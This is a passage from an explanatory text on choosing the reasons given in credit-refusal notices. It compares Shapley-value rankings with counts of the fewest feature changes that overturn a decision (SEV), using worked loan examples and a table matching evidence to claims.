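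Sudjianto and Burakov also measure how much a factor adds to the evidence of default once we know the rest of the file. If the probability of default is 10% before we know the applicant's credit use and 20% after, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. This measure could help a lender understand risk, but they say it isn't a reason for the refusal, because it describes the applicants rather than the model's score.

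### When the largest shares leave out the best correction

Even with a fixed reference, the factors with the largest shares may not be the most useful reasons. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization (the share of the credit limit in use) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency raises them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

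Switching the credit history produces the full change of 4 in the half of the possible orders where it comes after utilization, and no change in the other half. Its average effect is therefore 2, and the same is true of utilization.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the log-odds if we correct only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
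| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Suppose the applicant is 3.5 above the cutoff. Correcting the utilization figure alone would lead to approval, but correcting either named factor alone would not. If the high utilization was a mistake in the credit file, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it.

Ranking the factors by the last column instead doesn't always help. A two-reason notice would then name credit history and utilization, but correcting both removes only 4 because they share a single effect. Correcting delinquency and inquiries removes 5.5. The best pair is delinquency and either of the interacting factors. Correcting that pair removes 7, but neither ranking selects it. Shanklin and colleagues also note that measuring effects individually misses factors that can stand in for each other, like the late payment and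 the debt in the loan model.

Which ranking is better depends on what "principal reason" means. If it means a factor that accounts for a large share of the difference from an approved applicant, the Shapley ranking is right. But the regulation doesn't define it that way, and the notices are also supposed to help people improve their applications and correct errors. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open.

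For this applicant, the lender can avoid the choice by naming all four factors. When there are too many to name, it could at least run the model on corrected versions of the file. There is a strong case for naming in the notice any factor whose correction alone would overturn the refusal, even if its Shapley share is small.

### Counting the changes that overturn a decision

Instead of dividing up the score, we can count how many features have to change. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, call this count the Sparse Explanation Value, or SEV. It uses a reference profile with typical values, such as the average or median of each feature, and comes in two main versions:

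- SEV+ starts from an approved reference and counts the fewest features that we must set to the applicant's values to get a refusal.
- SEV− starts from the refused applicant and counts the fewest features that we must set to the reference values to get an approval.

In the paper's example, the applicant rents a home, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The reference has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. Raising the reference's loan amount to the applicant's is enough to make the model reject the reference, so SEV+ is 1. But lowering the applicant's loan amount to the reference's isn't enough to make the model accept the applicant. The applicant would also need the reference's housing or education, so SEV− is 2.

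The loan model gives the opposite result when the reference is all zeros. SEV+ is 2, because a refusal requires the card balance and either the late payment or the debt. SEV− is 1, because lowering the card balance alone leads to a loan. SEV+ is the size of the smallest sufficient subset under a fixed replacement, and SEV− is the size of the smallest group whose removal overturns the decision.

We can find both by trying single features, then pairs, then larger groups. Sun and colleagues report that this usually takes milliseconds because the counts are small. For the applicant who was 3.5 above the cutoff, SEV− is 1, and the search would find the utilization figure that the Shapley ranking left out.

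Most methods that look for changes to overturn a decision minimise the total size of the changes, so they may adjust many features slightly and move the applicant just past the cutoff. SEV looks for the fewest changes, however large, so its explanations are shorter. Sun and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who made up their own alternatives chose typical members of the other class rather than borderline ones.

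A third version, restricted SEV, leaves out features that the applicant can't change or that the lender doesn't want to mention, such as age. It is useful for advice but risky for choosing the reasons in a notice. If age was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender must state it even though the applicant can't change it.

A low SEV− may mean only that the applicant was close to the cutoff. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least twenty of forty adverse facts, and an applicant has exactly twenty. Correcting any one of them leads to a loan, so SEV− is 1, but the refusal needed all twenty, so SEV+ is 20. The lender should therefore report both counts. Sun and colleagues found low SEVs for most common kinds of model and conclude that complex models often base their decisions on only a few factors, but this doesn't follow from a low SEV−.

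### Matching the statement to the evidence

Explanation methods often disagree with each other, as tests do. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every such method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

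The simplest way to report an assumption for a selected subset is to include it in the sentence that states the result, as the table does for the loan model. The evidence in the table concerns the applicant with all four features, except where it mentions other applicants or rules.

| Evidence | Statement it supports |
|---|---|
| Keeping A and C and setting the rest to zero preserves the refusal | "These features were enough for the refusal when zeros replaced the others." |
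| The refusal survives every combination of B and D | "These features guarantee a refusal, whatever the values of the others." |
| Changing C alone leads to a loan | "Changing the card balance changes the decision for this applicant." |
| Changing A or B alone has no effect, but changing both leads to a loan | "The refusal depends on this pair, and either feature can stand in for the other." |
| Changing A alone changes the decision for some other applicants | "The model relies on late payments, but clearing this one would not be enough to get this applicant a loan." |
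| D predicts refusals, but switching it in 4,000 files changes no decision | "This feature predicts refusals, and we found no case in which it affected one." |
| C has the largest Shapley value against a stated approved profile | "The card balance has the largest share of the difference from this profile." |
| SEV− is 1 for a stated reference | "Setting one feature to its reference value is enough to overturn the refusal." |
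| Only a predictor trained with the selector recovers the decision | "This predictor can recover the decision from what the selector shows." |
| Every rule with 98% accuracy at predicting defaults uses C | "Any rule this accurate on these applicants relies on the card balance." |
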